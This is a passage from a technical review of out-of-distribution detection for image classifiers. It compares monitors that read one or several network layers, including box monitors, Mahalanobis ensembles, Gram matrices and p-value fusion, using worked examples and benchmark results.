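Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average prediction loss that any predictor in V can achieve without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with it. Unlike mutual information, the difference between these losses can increase through computation. Decryption increases it, and so can the layers of a network. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the computation only makes existing information easier to use.

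Whether a monitor can detect an anomaly at a given layer depends on the kind of score it computes. Suppose one early neuron outputs brightness plus the strength of some pattern, and another outputs brightness alone. In familiar images, brightness ranges from 0 to 10 and pattern strength from 0 to 1. An unfamiliar image with brightness 5 and pattern strength 3 produces the values 8 and 5. Both lie inside their normal ranges, so a box monitor accepts the image. If a later neuron subtracts the second value from the first, it outputs 3, far outside its normal range of 0 to 1. The later layer adds no information, but it removes the harmless variation in brightness that hid the anomaly. A Mahalanobis score could have found the same anomaly at the early layer.

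Real early layers have this problem on a much larger scale. Each of their many thousands of activations responds to a small patch of the image, and shifting an object by a few pixels or dimming the light changes many of them. Global average pooling makes the layer manageable by keeping only the mean of each channel, but the chain of inequalities then no longer holds. Later layers receive the full feature map, so they can use spatial patterns that pooling has removed from the monitor's input. The theory therefore can't predict which pooled layer will work best.

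### An early monitor that reads one early layer

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) built a monitor that uses the output of one layer, usually well before the end. They average the absolute activations in each channel and train a one-class support vector machine on the averages. This algorithm learns a boundary around normal examples without needing abnormal ones.

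They do use unfamiliar pictures to choose the layer. For each layer, they train a one-class model on the classifier's training images and measure its errors on familiar test images and one unfamiliar dataset, then keep the layer with the fewest errors. The unfamiliar dataset is Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) for the digit classifier and TinyImageNet (everyday photographs) for the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers.

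The procedure chose the second convolutional layer for the digit classifier and for a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-44, it chose the thirteenth residual layer on CIFAR-10 and the ninth on CIFAR-100. A standard ResNet-44 has 21 residual blocks, so the thirteenth is slightly past the middle, although Abdelzad and colleagues call all the chosen layers low-level.

With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the early-layer monitor for the ResNet wrongly accepted 2.5% of scenes from the LSUN dataset and 4.4% of house-number images. Softmax confidence accepted 27.8% and 21.2%. ODIN, which adjusts the softmax and slightly alters the input to better separate CIFAR-10 images from the others, accepted 8.7% and 9.8%. But for a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, the early-layer monitor did slightly worse than ODIN, accepting 51.9% of TinyImageNet images compared with 50.7%.

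These comparisons change the scoring method as well as the layer, so they can't show how much the layer contributed. The search by Abdelzad and colleagues is a better test because it applied the same one-class model throughout the network. On CIFAR-10, the thirteenth residual layer had the lowest error for all four unfamiliar datasets. But three of the four consist of larger photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Shrinking may leave similar traces in their fine detail, which could partly explain why the same layer worked best for all three.

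### Choosing the best hidden layer in hindsight

Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, searched for the best layer separately for each kind of unfamiliar data. Their starting point is the energy score, which combines the class scores z_c into one number:

E = −log Σ_c exp(z_c).

One large class score makes the energy low, so high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. For class scores of 8, 0 and 0, the energy is about −8.0, and for 1, 1 and 0 it is about −1.9. To score a hidden layer, Guglielmo and Masana replaced the class scores in the formula with the layer's activations. They did this for every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, then used the true labels of which inputs were familiar and unfamiliar to find the layer with the highest AUROC. They call this hypothetical procedure "best hidden layer".

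| Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC, class scores | AUROC, best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.864 | 0.882 |
| TinyImageNet (near) | 0.888 | 0.923 |
| Places (far) | 0.893 | 0.921 |
| Textures (far) | 0.895 | 0.935 |
| House numbers (far) | 0.918 | 0.985 |
| Handwritten digits (far) | 0.943 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 with brightness changed | 0.565 | 0.830 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.713 | 0.967 |
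| CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.844 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 with glass blur | 0.858 | 0.885 |

The best hidden layer beat the class scores on all six datasets of new content, by an average of about 0.04, and on all 19 types of corruption, by an average of about 0.16. The best layers for new content tended to be late in the network. For corruptions, layers throughout the network beat the class scores, and Guglielmo and Masana single out the first layers as good candidates because these layers respond to edges and local intensity.

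Across three architectures and four training sets, the best hidden layer beat the class scores in ten of twelve far-OOD comparisons but only six of twelve near-OOD ones. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the best hidden layer had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.809 for the class scores. The best hidden layer can do worse than the class scores because the search covers only hidden layers.

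The comparison also provides little evidence about the penultimate layer, because Guglielmo and Masana use the class scores as their baseline. The penultimate layer is itself a hidden layer, so the best hidden layer could outperform the class scores without being an early layer.

### Why hindsight gives an upper bound

An oracle is a procedure that picks a layer after seeing the correct answers. Suppose layer A has an AUROC of 0.95 on fog and 0.60 on new animals, while layer B has 0.70 and 0.90. The oracle uses A for fog and B for animals, for an average of 0.925. An engineer who must choose one layer in advance gets an average of 0.775 with A or 0.80 with B. The oracle's result is an upper bound on what any one of these layers could achieve with the same score and test data. A real monitor can't choose layers this way because it would need to know which kind of unfamiliar input will arrive.

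Guglielmo and Masana's oracle also chooses the direction of the score. In some layers, unfamiliar pictures had lower energy than familiar ones. For those layers, the reported AUROC is calculated with low energy as the sign of an unfamiliar picture, so 0.30 becomes 0.70. An engineer without unfamiliar data wouldn't know which direction to use. Taking the maximum over many layers can also inflate the AUROC through chance differences in the test data.

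Their usable alternative collects the energies of all layers into one vector and measures how unusual that vector is. On CIFAR-10, none of the three versions matched the class scores on average:

| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Class scores | 0.876 | 0.912 |
| Best hidden layer (oracle) | 0.903 | 0.960 |
| All layers, nearest neighbours | 0.851 | 0.890 |
| All layers, reconstruction error | 0.818 | 0.862 |
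| All layers, Mahalanobis distance | 0.665 | 0.876 |

The Mahalanobis version beat the class scores on digits, house numbers and textures, but performed very poorly on near-OOD images and Places. So the hidden layers held useful signals, but these ways of combining them didn't recover the oracle's advantage.

Guglielmo and Masana also trained a network with ImageNet pictures as examples of unfamiliar inputs, penalising every hidden convolutional layer that did not give these pictures higher energy than CIFAR-10 pictures. The far-OOD AUROC rose to 0.985, from 0.904 for the best hidden layer of a comparable network without the penalty, but classification accuracy fell from 82.3% to 78.2%. The training also transferred poorly to corrupted images. For zoom blur, the AUROC was 0.661, below even the 0.794 of the ordinary class scores.

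### How far the kind of shift determines the best layer

In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) compared the penultimate layer with other layers using the same score. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays of patients without medical devices, then computed the Mahalanobis distance after every operation in the network. For detecting X-rays that showed a pacemaker, the AUROC was 0.571 at the penultimate layer and 0.751 at the best point in the network. For a network trained only on men, the AUROC for detecting X-rays of women was 0.556 at the penultimate layer and 0.722 at the best point.

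These best points again come from an oracle, but they show that a monitor on the last hidden layer can miss signals that are readable in other layers. When Anthony and Kamnitsas divided the network into four successive parts, the pacemaker was easiest to detect in the fourth and the change of sex in the third, so moving back a short distance from the penultimate layer can evidently be enough. Artificial grey squares, though, were easier to detect in earlier layers.

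Whether a shift is covariate or semantic only partly predicts which layer detects it best. The results for corruptions support using early layers for covariate shift, and the MNIST experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, in which later layers detected new digits better, supports using late layers for semantic shift. But Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found exceptions to both patterns. They compared layers of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, using one scoring method throughout. Corrupted ImageNet pictures were easiest to detect at earlier layers, and NINCO, a set of new object classes, was easiest to detect at the final layer, which fits the patterns. But close-up photographs of textures, which count as semantic shift, were also easiest to detect at earlier layers. ImageNet-R, which shows known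 classes as drawings, sculptures and other renditions, counts as covariate shift but was easiest to detect at the final layer.

The level of detail at which unfamiliar pictures differ from known ones may be a better guide to which layer works best. Noise and surface textures change local patterns, which early layers represent directly. A drawing of a dog differs from a photograph in both overall style and local detail, and a new animal may share nearly all its local patterns with known ones. This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies used it to predict the best layer in advance.

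The best layer can also change when corruption affects familiar and unfamiliar images alike, as when fog covers a whole road scene and the monitor must still detect new classes. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and LSUN scenes as the unfamiliar data. Gaussian noise made the two datasets harder to separate in late layers, while defocus blur did so in early layers. Both corruptions are covariate shifts, so knowing only that a covariate shift had occurred wouldn't tell an engineer which layer to use.

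The best choice of layers also depends on the training data. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that the best combinations of layers were fairly consistent for one familiar dataset but differed greatly between datasets. In *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) select a layer for each input rather than using a fixed one, and they don't use unfamiliar data in training.

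The kind of shift is therefore a useful first guide to which layer to monitor, especially for noise and other changes in local detail, but it doesn't determine the best layer.

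## How can readings from several layers be combined?

An engineer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive can't be sure of picking the right layer, so it makes sense to read several. The network already computes all their activations, but the monitor must combine them into one decision. It can run a complete check at each layer and merge the verdicts, join the activations into one vector and check that, or compute a score at each layer and merge the scores. According to *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024), most work on merging scores applies the same scoring formula at different layers of a network.

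### One monitor per layer

The box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues extends easily to several layers. Let v_ℓ(x) be the activations at layer ℓ, ŷ the class that the network predicts, and B_ℓ,ŷ the boxes stored for that class at that layer. The monitor accepts the prediction only if

v_ℓ(x) ∈ B_ℓ,ŷ for every monitored layer ℓ.

In the earlier zebra example, this rule would raise an alarm because the first layer's box rejects the zebra.

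The rule requires neither unfamiliar data nor a common scale for the layers. But it assumes that one odd layer justifies an alarm, however normal the others look. It also treats an activation just inside its range the same as one in the middle.

Adding a layer to this monitor can turn an acceptance into an alarm but never the reverse. The monitor therefore catches at least as many bad inputs as before and raises at least as many false alarms.

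### Joining the activations into one vector

As an alternative, Henzinger and colleagues considered concatenating the layers' outputs. If two layers output (0.2, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), a single monitor receives (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.1). They call this option more precise because it captures how neurons in different layers depend on each other.

With only one box per class, a monitor on the joined layers accepts the same inputs as separate monitors that must all accept, because a box checks each neuron separately. The two designs can differ when the monitor splits a class into clusters and stores a box for each. Suppose half the training images of a class give a value near 1 at a neuron in each of two layers, while the other half give a value near 5 at both. Separate monitors store a box around 1 and a box around 5 at each layer, so they accept a new image that gives 1 at the earlier layer and 5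 at the later one. A joint monitor rejects that image because it has boxes only around (1, 1) and (5, 5).

Henzinger and colleagues nevertheless chose separate monitors. They argue that dependencies between layers matter less because a network is hierarchical, with each layer building on the one before. They also point out that longer vectors are harder to work with, especially for clustering. Distances between vectors tend to become similar in high dimensions, which makes meaningful groups hard to find. This difficulty is well known, but the argument about dependencies is only a judgement, and they report no experiment with joined layers.

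### Testing every combination of three layers

In 2019, Henzinger and colleagues tested the all-accept rule on MNIST. They trained a small network on some of the ten digits and treated the rest as unfamiliar. They monitored the last three hidden layers, testing each layer alone, each pair, and all three together.

Monitoring more layers produced more alarms, and most of the additional alarms were correct. The last hidden layer was nearly sufficient by itself when the network had been trained on many digit classes. When it had been trained on only a few, combinations of layers detected more unfamiliar digits than any single layer did.

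This may be because a network trained to separate only two digits discards more of the information that would distinguish the other eight. Henzinger and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The benefit also looks smaller when many digits are known because they report correct alarms as a share of all test images. About 80% of the test images are unfamiliar with two known digits, but only about 10% are with nine. If using extra layers helped the monitor detect another tenth of the unfamiliar images, the bar in their chart would grow by eight percentage points in the first case and by one in the second.

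A more serious problem is that a monitor with more layers was bound to raise at least as many alarms as one with fewer. A fairer test would shrink the single-layer monitor's boxes until both monitors had the same false-alarm rate. Henzinger and colleagues describe how to resize boxes, but they did not use this method to compare the layers. The experiment therefore supports using several layers when few classes are known, but it does not show how much of the gain a stricter single-layer monitor could have matched.

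Another of their MNIST experiments compared adding layers with describing one layer more precisely, using octagons, which are boxes with additional limits on how pairs of neurons can vary together. Plain boxes at four layers detected more unfamiliar digits than octagons at the second-to-last layer and raised fewer false alarms, so their advantage can't simply come from raising more alarms. The boxes also took 2 seconds to process the test images, compared with 121 for the octagons.

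### Adding an "uncertain" verdict

The boxes described so far record only correct predictions. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, added boxes for the training images that a network wrongly assigns to each class. A sub-monitor for one class at one layer then has three possible verdicts:

- It accepts if the activations lie only in a box of correct predictions.
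- It reports uncertainty if they lie both in a box of correct predictions and in a box of wrong ones.
- It rejects in all other cases.

Suppose a layer has one neuron, whose value ranges from 0.2 to 0.6 for correct predictions of a class and from 0.5 to 0.9 for wrong ones. The sub-monitor accepts a value of 0.3, reports uncertainty at 0.55 and rejects 0.7. It also rejects 0.95, which lies outside both ranges.

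A high rate of uncertain verdicts can mean that the boxes are too large or that the network doesn't separate the classes well. Wu and colleagues found that they could usually remove the uncertainty on MNIST by splitting the training vectors into more clusters, but they warn against splitting so far that a box contains a single training vector. The boxes for wrong predictions are also built from very little data. The network classified 99.76% of the 60,000 training images correctly, which leaves about 144 errors, or roughly 14 per predicted digit.

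Wu and colleagues place sub-monitors at several layers but define the verdict for only one layer at a time. They give no rule for when layers disagree. An engineer could extend the all-accept rule by rejecting an input if any layer rejects it, and otherwise reporting uncertainty if any layer is uncertain.

Wu and colleagues also compared individual layers rather than combinations. They built 480 monitors, covering the last four layers of a network, ten classes and twelve clustering settings. For the MNIST network, the output layer usually gave the best trade-off between catching unfamiliar images and avoiding false alarms. For a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the fourth-to-last layer was better than the last three in most cases. They concluded that there was no general law for predicting the best layer. This is a reason to try several layers, but it isn't evidence that combining them works.

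### A weighted sum of layer scores

A monitor can preserve near misses by merging scores instead of verdicts. In 2018, Lee and colleagues computed their Mahalanobis score at the end of every block of a network, using separate class means and a separate covariance matrix for each. The combined score is

S(x) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x),

where M_ℓ(x) is the score at layer ℓ and α_ℓ its weight. A low total is suspicious.

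To find the weights, Lee and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that here estimates the probability that an input is familiar:

P(familiar | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x))).

Training adjusts the weights and the constant b until the probability is high for familiar examples and low for unfamiliar ones. A layer that doesn't help separate them should get a weight near zero, so including it should do little harm.

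The weakness of this design is that it needs examples of unfamiliar inputs to set its weights. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 unfamiliar ones, and took the unfamiliar ones from the same dataset that the monitor then had to detect. For example, they set the weights of a monitor meant to detect images of house numbers using other images of house numbers. Before deployment, nobody can collect examples of every kind of unfamiliar input.

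For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a monitor using only the penultimate layer detected 54.5% of house-number images as unfamiliar, at a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. Using all the layers raised this to 91.5%. Lee and colleagues achieved a similar gain with the penultimate layer alone by slightly shifting each image's pixels before scoring it, in the direction that raised its confidence score. This made familiar and unfamiliar images easier to separate, and the monitor detected 92.3% of the house numbers. Both changes together raised the figure to 96.4%.

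This experiment used the penultimate layer as its baseline rather than the best single layer. Lee and colleagues had found that some earlier layers did better than the final features on other unfamiliar images, so part of the improvement could have come from giving one good layer a large weight.

They also tried fitting the weights without any unfamiliar photographs, using adversarial versions of familiar images instead. They made these with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the monitor detected 91.4% of LSUN scenes with either set of weights. But for a ResNet trained on the same data, fitting the weights to adversarial images reduced detection of LSUN scenes from 90.9% to 56.6%, and of house numbers from 91.9% to 41.9%. The adversarial images were evidently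 a poor guide to which layers of the ResNet would reveal house numbers.

A linear sum also fixes how much a high score at one layer can compensate for a low score at another. Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, illustrate the problem with two scores per input, where a straight boundary fitted to one group of unfamiliar inputs can leave another group on the familiar side. Some monitors avoid the linear sum by training a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the scores. Others use the image's complexity to decide which layer to read.

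### Equal weights and a common scale

The simplest way to combine layer scores without fitting weights is to weight them equally. *Multi-layer Aggregation as a key to feature-based OOD detection* (2023) computes a score l_i at each of the N convolutional layers of networks that outline brain tumours in MRI scans, then averages the scores as (1/N) Σ_i l_i.

Gul and colleagues use the same rule in their 2026 monitor. For each class c and layer ℓ, they average the pooled activation vectors of familiar images and scale the result to length 1, which gives a prototype p_ℓ,c. The layer's score for a new image is the cosine similarity between its pooled vector z_ℓ(x) and the closest prototype,

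m_ℓ(x) = max_c cos(z_ℓ(x), p_ℓ,c),

and the suspicion score is one minus the average of m_ℓ over the layers. This requires labelled familiar images but no unfamiliar ones.

Gul and colleagues compared equal weights with three schemes that gave most weight to the earliest, middle or deepest of three stages. Equal weights did best on all their datasets, but they tested only these four hand-picked schemes, so other weights might do better. They also used only the network's last three stages, which amounts to giving earlier layers a weight of zero.

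A plain average is reasonable for cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1 at every layer. It works less well for Mahalanobis distances, because a familiar input's squared distance is typically about equal to the number of features if they follow the assumed Gaussian. In a ResNet-50, that would be about 256 after the first stage and 2,048 after the last. A plain average would then mostly reflect the last stage, and ordinary variation there could hide a large anomaly in the first. Joining the activations into one vector and computing a single Mahalanobis distance has a similar problem, because the widest layer contributes the most terms.

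Rescaling every layer's scores to between 0 and 1 doesn't fully solve this. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) points out that scores can have differently shaped distributions, so the same rescaled value may be common for one score and rare for another. Its method first converts each score into a p-value, the share of familiar inputs that look at least as suspicious. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (2024) does the same for scores from different layers. For familiar inputs, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every layer, whatever the original scale.

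One way to merge the p-values is Fisher's method, which computes

F = −2 Σ_ℓ ln p_ℓ.

Fisher's method can flag an input that looks only mildly unusual at each layer. If three layers each give a p-value of 0.10, none of them raises an alarm at a per-layer threshold of 0.05. Fisher's method combines the three p-values into F = 13.8. If the layers were independent, only about 3% of familiar inputs would reach a value that high, so the combined test would raise an alarm at the 5% level.

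But the layers of a network are not independent, since each one computes its output from the one before. If the three layers in the example all repeated the same information, the correct combined p-value would still be 0.10, and Fisher's method would overstate the evidence. *Combine and Conquer* therefore adds a correction for correlated p-values.

Other monitors combine readings from units smaller than layers. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a monitor by Haroush and colleagues that computes a p-value for each class, layer and channel, then merges them with Fisher's and Simes' methods. Magesh and colleagues instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to handle many tests at once, and obtained a guarantee on the false-alarm rate.

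### Checking which channels respond together

Average pooling discards where in the image each channel responds before any of these rules can use that information. The channel in the earlier example has the values 0, 0, 0 and 12, with a mean of 3. A second channel with the values 12, 0, 0 and 0 has the same mean. If the second channel's 12 moved to the last position, both means would still be 3, even though the two channels would now respond at the same place.

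Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, built a monitor that can detect this difference. They write a layer's feature map as a matrix F_ℓ with one row per channel and one column per position. The Gram matrix is

G_ℓ = F_ℓ F_ℓᵀ.

The Gram matrix's entry for two channels is the sum of the products of their activations at each position. In the example, the entry is 0 when the strong responses are in different places and 12 × 12 = 144 when they coincide. Sastry and Oore call the entries feature correlations, but they are not correlations in the strict statistical sense, because stronger activations overall also make them larger. Other researchers had already used Gram matrices to represent the texture and style of images.

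To emphasise strong responses, Sastry and Oore also raise every activation to a power p before multiplying, and take the p-th root of the resulting entries:

G_ℓ^p = (F_ℓ^p (F_ℓ^p)ᵀ)^(1/p).

They use all powers from 1 to 10. In their tests, monitors that used a single higher power generally detected more than monitors that used a single lower power.

The next step resembles a box monitor. For each class, the monitor stores the lowest and highest value of every entry over the training images that the network assigns to that class. For a new image, it measures how far each entry falls outside its range for the predicted class. If an entry ranged from 100 to 150 in training, a new value of 120 has a deviation of 0. A value of 180 has a deviation of 30/150 = 0.2, and a value of 50 has a deviation of 50/100 = 0.5. The sum of these deviations at layer ℓ is δ_ℓ(x).

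To merge the layers, Sastry and Oore divide each sum by its average over held-out familiar images and add the results:

Δ(x) = Σ_ℓ δ_ℓ(x) / E[δ_ℓ].

Suppose familiar images have an average deviation of 2 at an early layer and 40 at a late one. A new image with deviations of 6 and 40 has a raw total of 46, only slightly above the usual 42. Dividing each deviation by its layer's average gives a total of 3 + 1 = 4, twice the usual 2, which makes the anomaly at the early layer much easier to notice.

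This is again a weighted sum, but the weights come from familiar images alone. They correct for differences in scale between layers but don't favour the layers that detect unfamiliar images best. The Gram matrices also compare channels only within a layer, so the monitor would miss an unusual combination of normal patterns at different layers.

A layer with 256 channels has 32,896 entries for each power, counting each pair of channels once. To reduce this number, Sastry and Oore stored only the sum of each row, which leaves 256 values per power. They report that this changed the results by less than 0.5%.

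They tested the method on the networks that Lee and colleagues had released. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it detected 80.8% of house numbers, again with 95% of familiar images accepted. That was worse than the Mahalanobis ensemble when its weights were fitted to house numbers, but much better than when they were fitted to adversarial images. The method also detected 96.6% of LSUN scenes, more than the ensemble did with either set of weights. So a multi-layer monitor can work well without unfamiliar examples, although the two methods differed in their scores as well as in how their weights were set.

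The method performed poorly on near-OOD inputs, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 network. When Sastry and Oore used one block of the network at a time, the earlier blocks were much more informative than the later ones for every combination of network and datasets they examined. Both findings are consistent with a score that responds to texture, since new objects in similar photographs may have familiar textures.

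### Treating the scores as a curve

The methods above ignore the order of the layers. Dadalto and colleagues argue that the order matters because an input passes through the layers one after another. They plot an input's scores from the first layer to the last and compare this curve with the typical curve of the training images. In principle, a curve could be abnormal even if every point on it were within the normal range for its layer.

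The score at each layer measures how far the activation vector z_ℓ extends in the direction of a class's mean vector μ_ℓ,y. The monitor averages this length over the classes, weighted by the probabilities σ_y(x) that the network assigns to them:

d_ℓ(x) = Σ_y σ_y(x) ‖z_ℓ‖ cos(z_ℓ, μ_ℓ,y).

If the network is almost certain that an image shows a horse, the score at each layer measures how strongly the activations point towards the average activations for horse images, and a low score is suspicious. For a ResNet-50, the curve of scores across layers has six points, one for the end of each of the four stages, one for the penultimate vector and one for the class scores. The penultimate vector is a pooled version of the last stage's output, so that stage appears twice.

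The monitor divides each score by the highest value that any training image reached at that layer. Averaging the rescaled training curves gives a reference curve ū. If φ̄(x) is the rescaled curve of a new input, its final score is the inner product

s(x) = Σ_ℓ φ̄_ℓ(x) ū_ℓ,

and the monitor raises an alarm if this is too low.

This formula is also a weighted sum of layer scores, as Dadalto and colleagues acknowledge when they call their method equivalent to a linear model. Unlike the Mahalanobis ensemble, it takes its weights from the average training curve and needs no unfamiliar data to set them. A layer receives a large weight if familiar images usually score close to the layer's maximum. Such a layer scores familiar images consistently, but unfamiliar images don't necessarily stand out there.

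Dadalto and colleagues compared several methods of combining the same layer scores in a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet. None of these methods was fitted on unfamiliar data. The table gives each method's average AUROC across four sets of unfamiliar images.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Penultimate layer only | 0.905 |
| Projection onto the average curve | 0.924 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.870 |
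| Euclidean distance | 0.869 |
| Isolation forest | 0.856 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.801 |

Every way of merging the layers except the projection did worse than the penultimate layer alone. Guglielmo and Masana got similar results with energies from all layers, so a poor merging rule can evidently waste the information that extra layers provide. The projection improved AUROC most on textures, from 0.907 to 0.975, but reduced it from 0.952 to 0.928 on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs. The comparison is more informative than most because it keeps the layer score fixed, but it doesn't include the best single layer.

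Dadalto and colleagues suggest that the other methods failed because they don't handle the sequential dependence between layers. But the Mahalanobis distance accounts for correlations between layers, and it did worst. Another possible reason is that distances flag unusually high scores as well as low ones, while the projection flags only low ones. A distance would therefore raise false alarms if familiar images sometimes scored very high.

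Adding more layers to the curve doesn't necessarily help. When Dadalto and colleagues added every convolutional layer inside the blocks, the curves became noisy. They proposed smoothing the curves or leaving out layers whose readings vary a lot across familiar images.

### Two inputs under different rules

A small example shows how much the verdict can depend on the combination rule. Suppose a monitor scores an input at each of three layers, with higher scores meaning that the input looks more familiar. Familiar inputs have average scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each layer. For simplicity, assume that the scores are Gaussian and independent across layers.

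Input A's scores of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.75 are somewhat low at every layer. Input B scores 0.30 at the first layer, which is very low, but has high scores of 0.80 and 0.90 at the others. Each threshold in the table produces false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs.

| Rule | Alarm if | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer must accept | a score is below 0.39, 0.49 or 0.59 at its layer | accept | alarm |
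| Weighted sum, weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | sum is below 0.64 | 0.68, accept | 0.82, accept |
| Weighted sum, weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | sum is below 0.52 | 0.50, alarm | 0.46, alarm |
| Projection onto the average curve | sum is below 1.29 | 1.26, alarm | 1.46, accept |

The all-accept rule accepts A because none of its scores is low enough by itself, and rejects B because of the first layer.

The two weighted sums use the same formula but give different results for both inputs. The first set of weights might come from fitting the monitor to new classes that stand out only at the last layer. Readings from the first layer, where B is abnormal, then have almost no effect. The second set might come from fitting it to noisy images that stand out early, so the first layer's reading determines the result.

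The projection uses the average scores as weights, so A's total is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.26. A scores slightly below average at all three layers, and together these shortfalls lower its total enough to raise an alarm. B passes because its high scores at the later layers nearly make up for its low score at the first, even though its curve has a very different shape from the average. B's score rises by 0.5 between the first two layers, compared with a typical rise of 0.1 for a familiar input.

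Using the distance from the average curve would reverse the projection's results. Measured in standard deviations, the squared distance is 3² + 1² + 1² = 11 for B and 1.5² + 1.5² + 0.5² = 4.75 for A. The threshold on the squared distance for 5% false alarms is 7.8, so the monitor would raise an alarm for B and accept A.

Now suppose that the scores of any two layers have a correlation of 0.9, like the two neurons in the earlier Mahalanobis example. An input with scores of 0.75, 0.55 and 0.80 is within 1.5 standard deviations of the average at every layer, but the drop from the first layer to the second gives it a squared Mahalanobis distance of 45, far above the threshold of 7.8. The projection gives it 1.48, close to the average of 1.49, and accepts it. The projection can therefore miss abnormally shaped curves, even though detecting them is the reason for looking at curves. However, the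 Mahalanobis distance, which would reject this input, came last in the DenseNet comparison, so an unusual shape may not have been what distinguished most of the unfamiliar images there.

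## Do multi-layer monitors work better for image classifiers?

In the DenseNet comparison by Dadalto and colleagues, only one of five rules for merging layers outperformed the penultimate layer alone. In tests on more networks and datasets, extra layers often help a monitor detect images with unfamiliar textures or styles. They help much less, and sometimes make detection worse, when new kinds of object appear in photographs similar to the training images. Researchers nearly always use the penultimate layer or another fixed layer as the baseline, so even a clear gain doesn't show that several layers beat the best single one.

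### The Mahalanobis ensemble and Gram matrices on a common benchmark

For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues ran nearly 40 methods on the same test images. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, which has 200 of ImageNet's thousand classes, and a ResNet-50 for the full ImageNet-1K. Two of the methods, the Mahalanobis ensemble of Lee and colleagues and the Gram matrices of Sastry and Oore, use features from several layers. The table compares their AUROC with that of softmax confidence and two penultimate-layer scores.

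| Familiar data, type of OOD | Softmax confidence | Nearest neighbour, penultimate | Mahalanobis, penultimate | Mahalanobis, several layers | Gram matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.880 | 0.906 | 0.842 | 0.604 | 0.587 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.907 | 0.930 | 0.897 | 0.739 | 0.717 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.803 | 0.802 | 0.587 | 0.463 | 0.517 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.778 | 0.824 | 0.694 | 0.660 | 0.734 |
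| ImageNet-200, near | 0.833 | 0.816 | 0.619 | 0.543 | 0.677 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 0.901 | 0.932 | 0.747 | 0.693 | 0.712 |
| ImageNet-1K, near | 0.760 | 0.711 | 0.554 | 0.497 | 0.617 |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 0.852 | 0.902 | 0.743 | 0.675 | 0.797 |

The two Mahalanobis columns are close to a controlled test of adding layers, because both use the same kind of score. The multi-layer ensemble did worse than the penultimate layer in all eight rows, by 0.03 to 0.24. Gram matrices did better than the penultimate Mahalanobis score in four rows, but worse than both softmax confidence and the nearest-neighbour score in every row.

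These results are far worse than those of Lee and colleagues, whose ensemble detected 91.5% of house numbers with a CIFAR-10 network. One likely reason is how Lee and colleagues set the layer weights. Zhang and colleagues list the Lee paper among those that tuned a method on the test data. OpenOOD instead provides separate unfamiliar images for tuning, such as 20 TinyImageNet classes that the CIFAR tests leave out. Layer weights tuned on those photographs may not work well for detecting house numbers.

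The test images also differ. Zhang and colleagues excluded shrunken versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet because resizing left obvious artefacts that made detection trivial. Early layers respond to fine detail, so monitors that use them would probably have gained the most from these artefacts.

Near-OOD images are much harder to detect from early-layer features. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from a larger collection called Tiny Images, so their pictures differ in content but hardly at all in low-level statistics. If an early layer's features don't separate the two sets, adding its score to the total mostly adds noise.

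Gram matrices don't need unfamiliar images for tuning, so badly fitted weights can't explain their results. They seem to work well only on certain kinds of image. Rajasekaran and colleagues list earlier CIFAR-10 results in which Gram matrices reached an AUROC of 0.995 on handwritten digits, 0.958 on house numbers and 0.954 on textures, but only 0.644 on photographs of places. These scores average 0.888, well above the 0.717 in OpenOOD v1.5, so implementation or network details must matter too.

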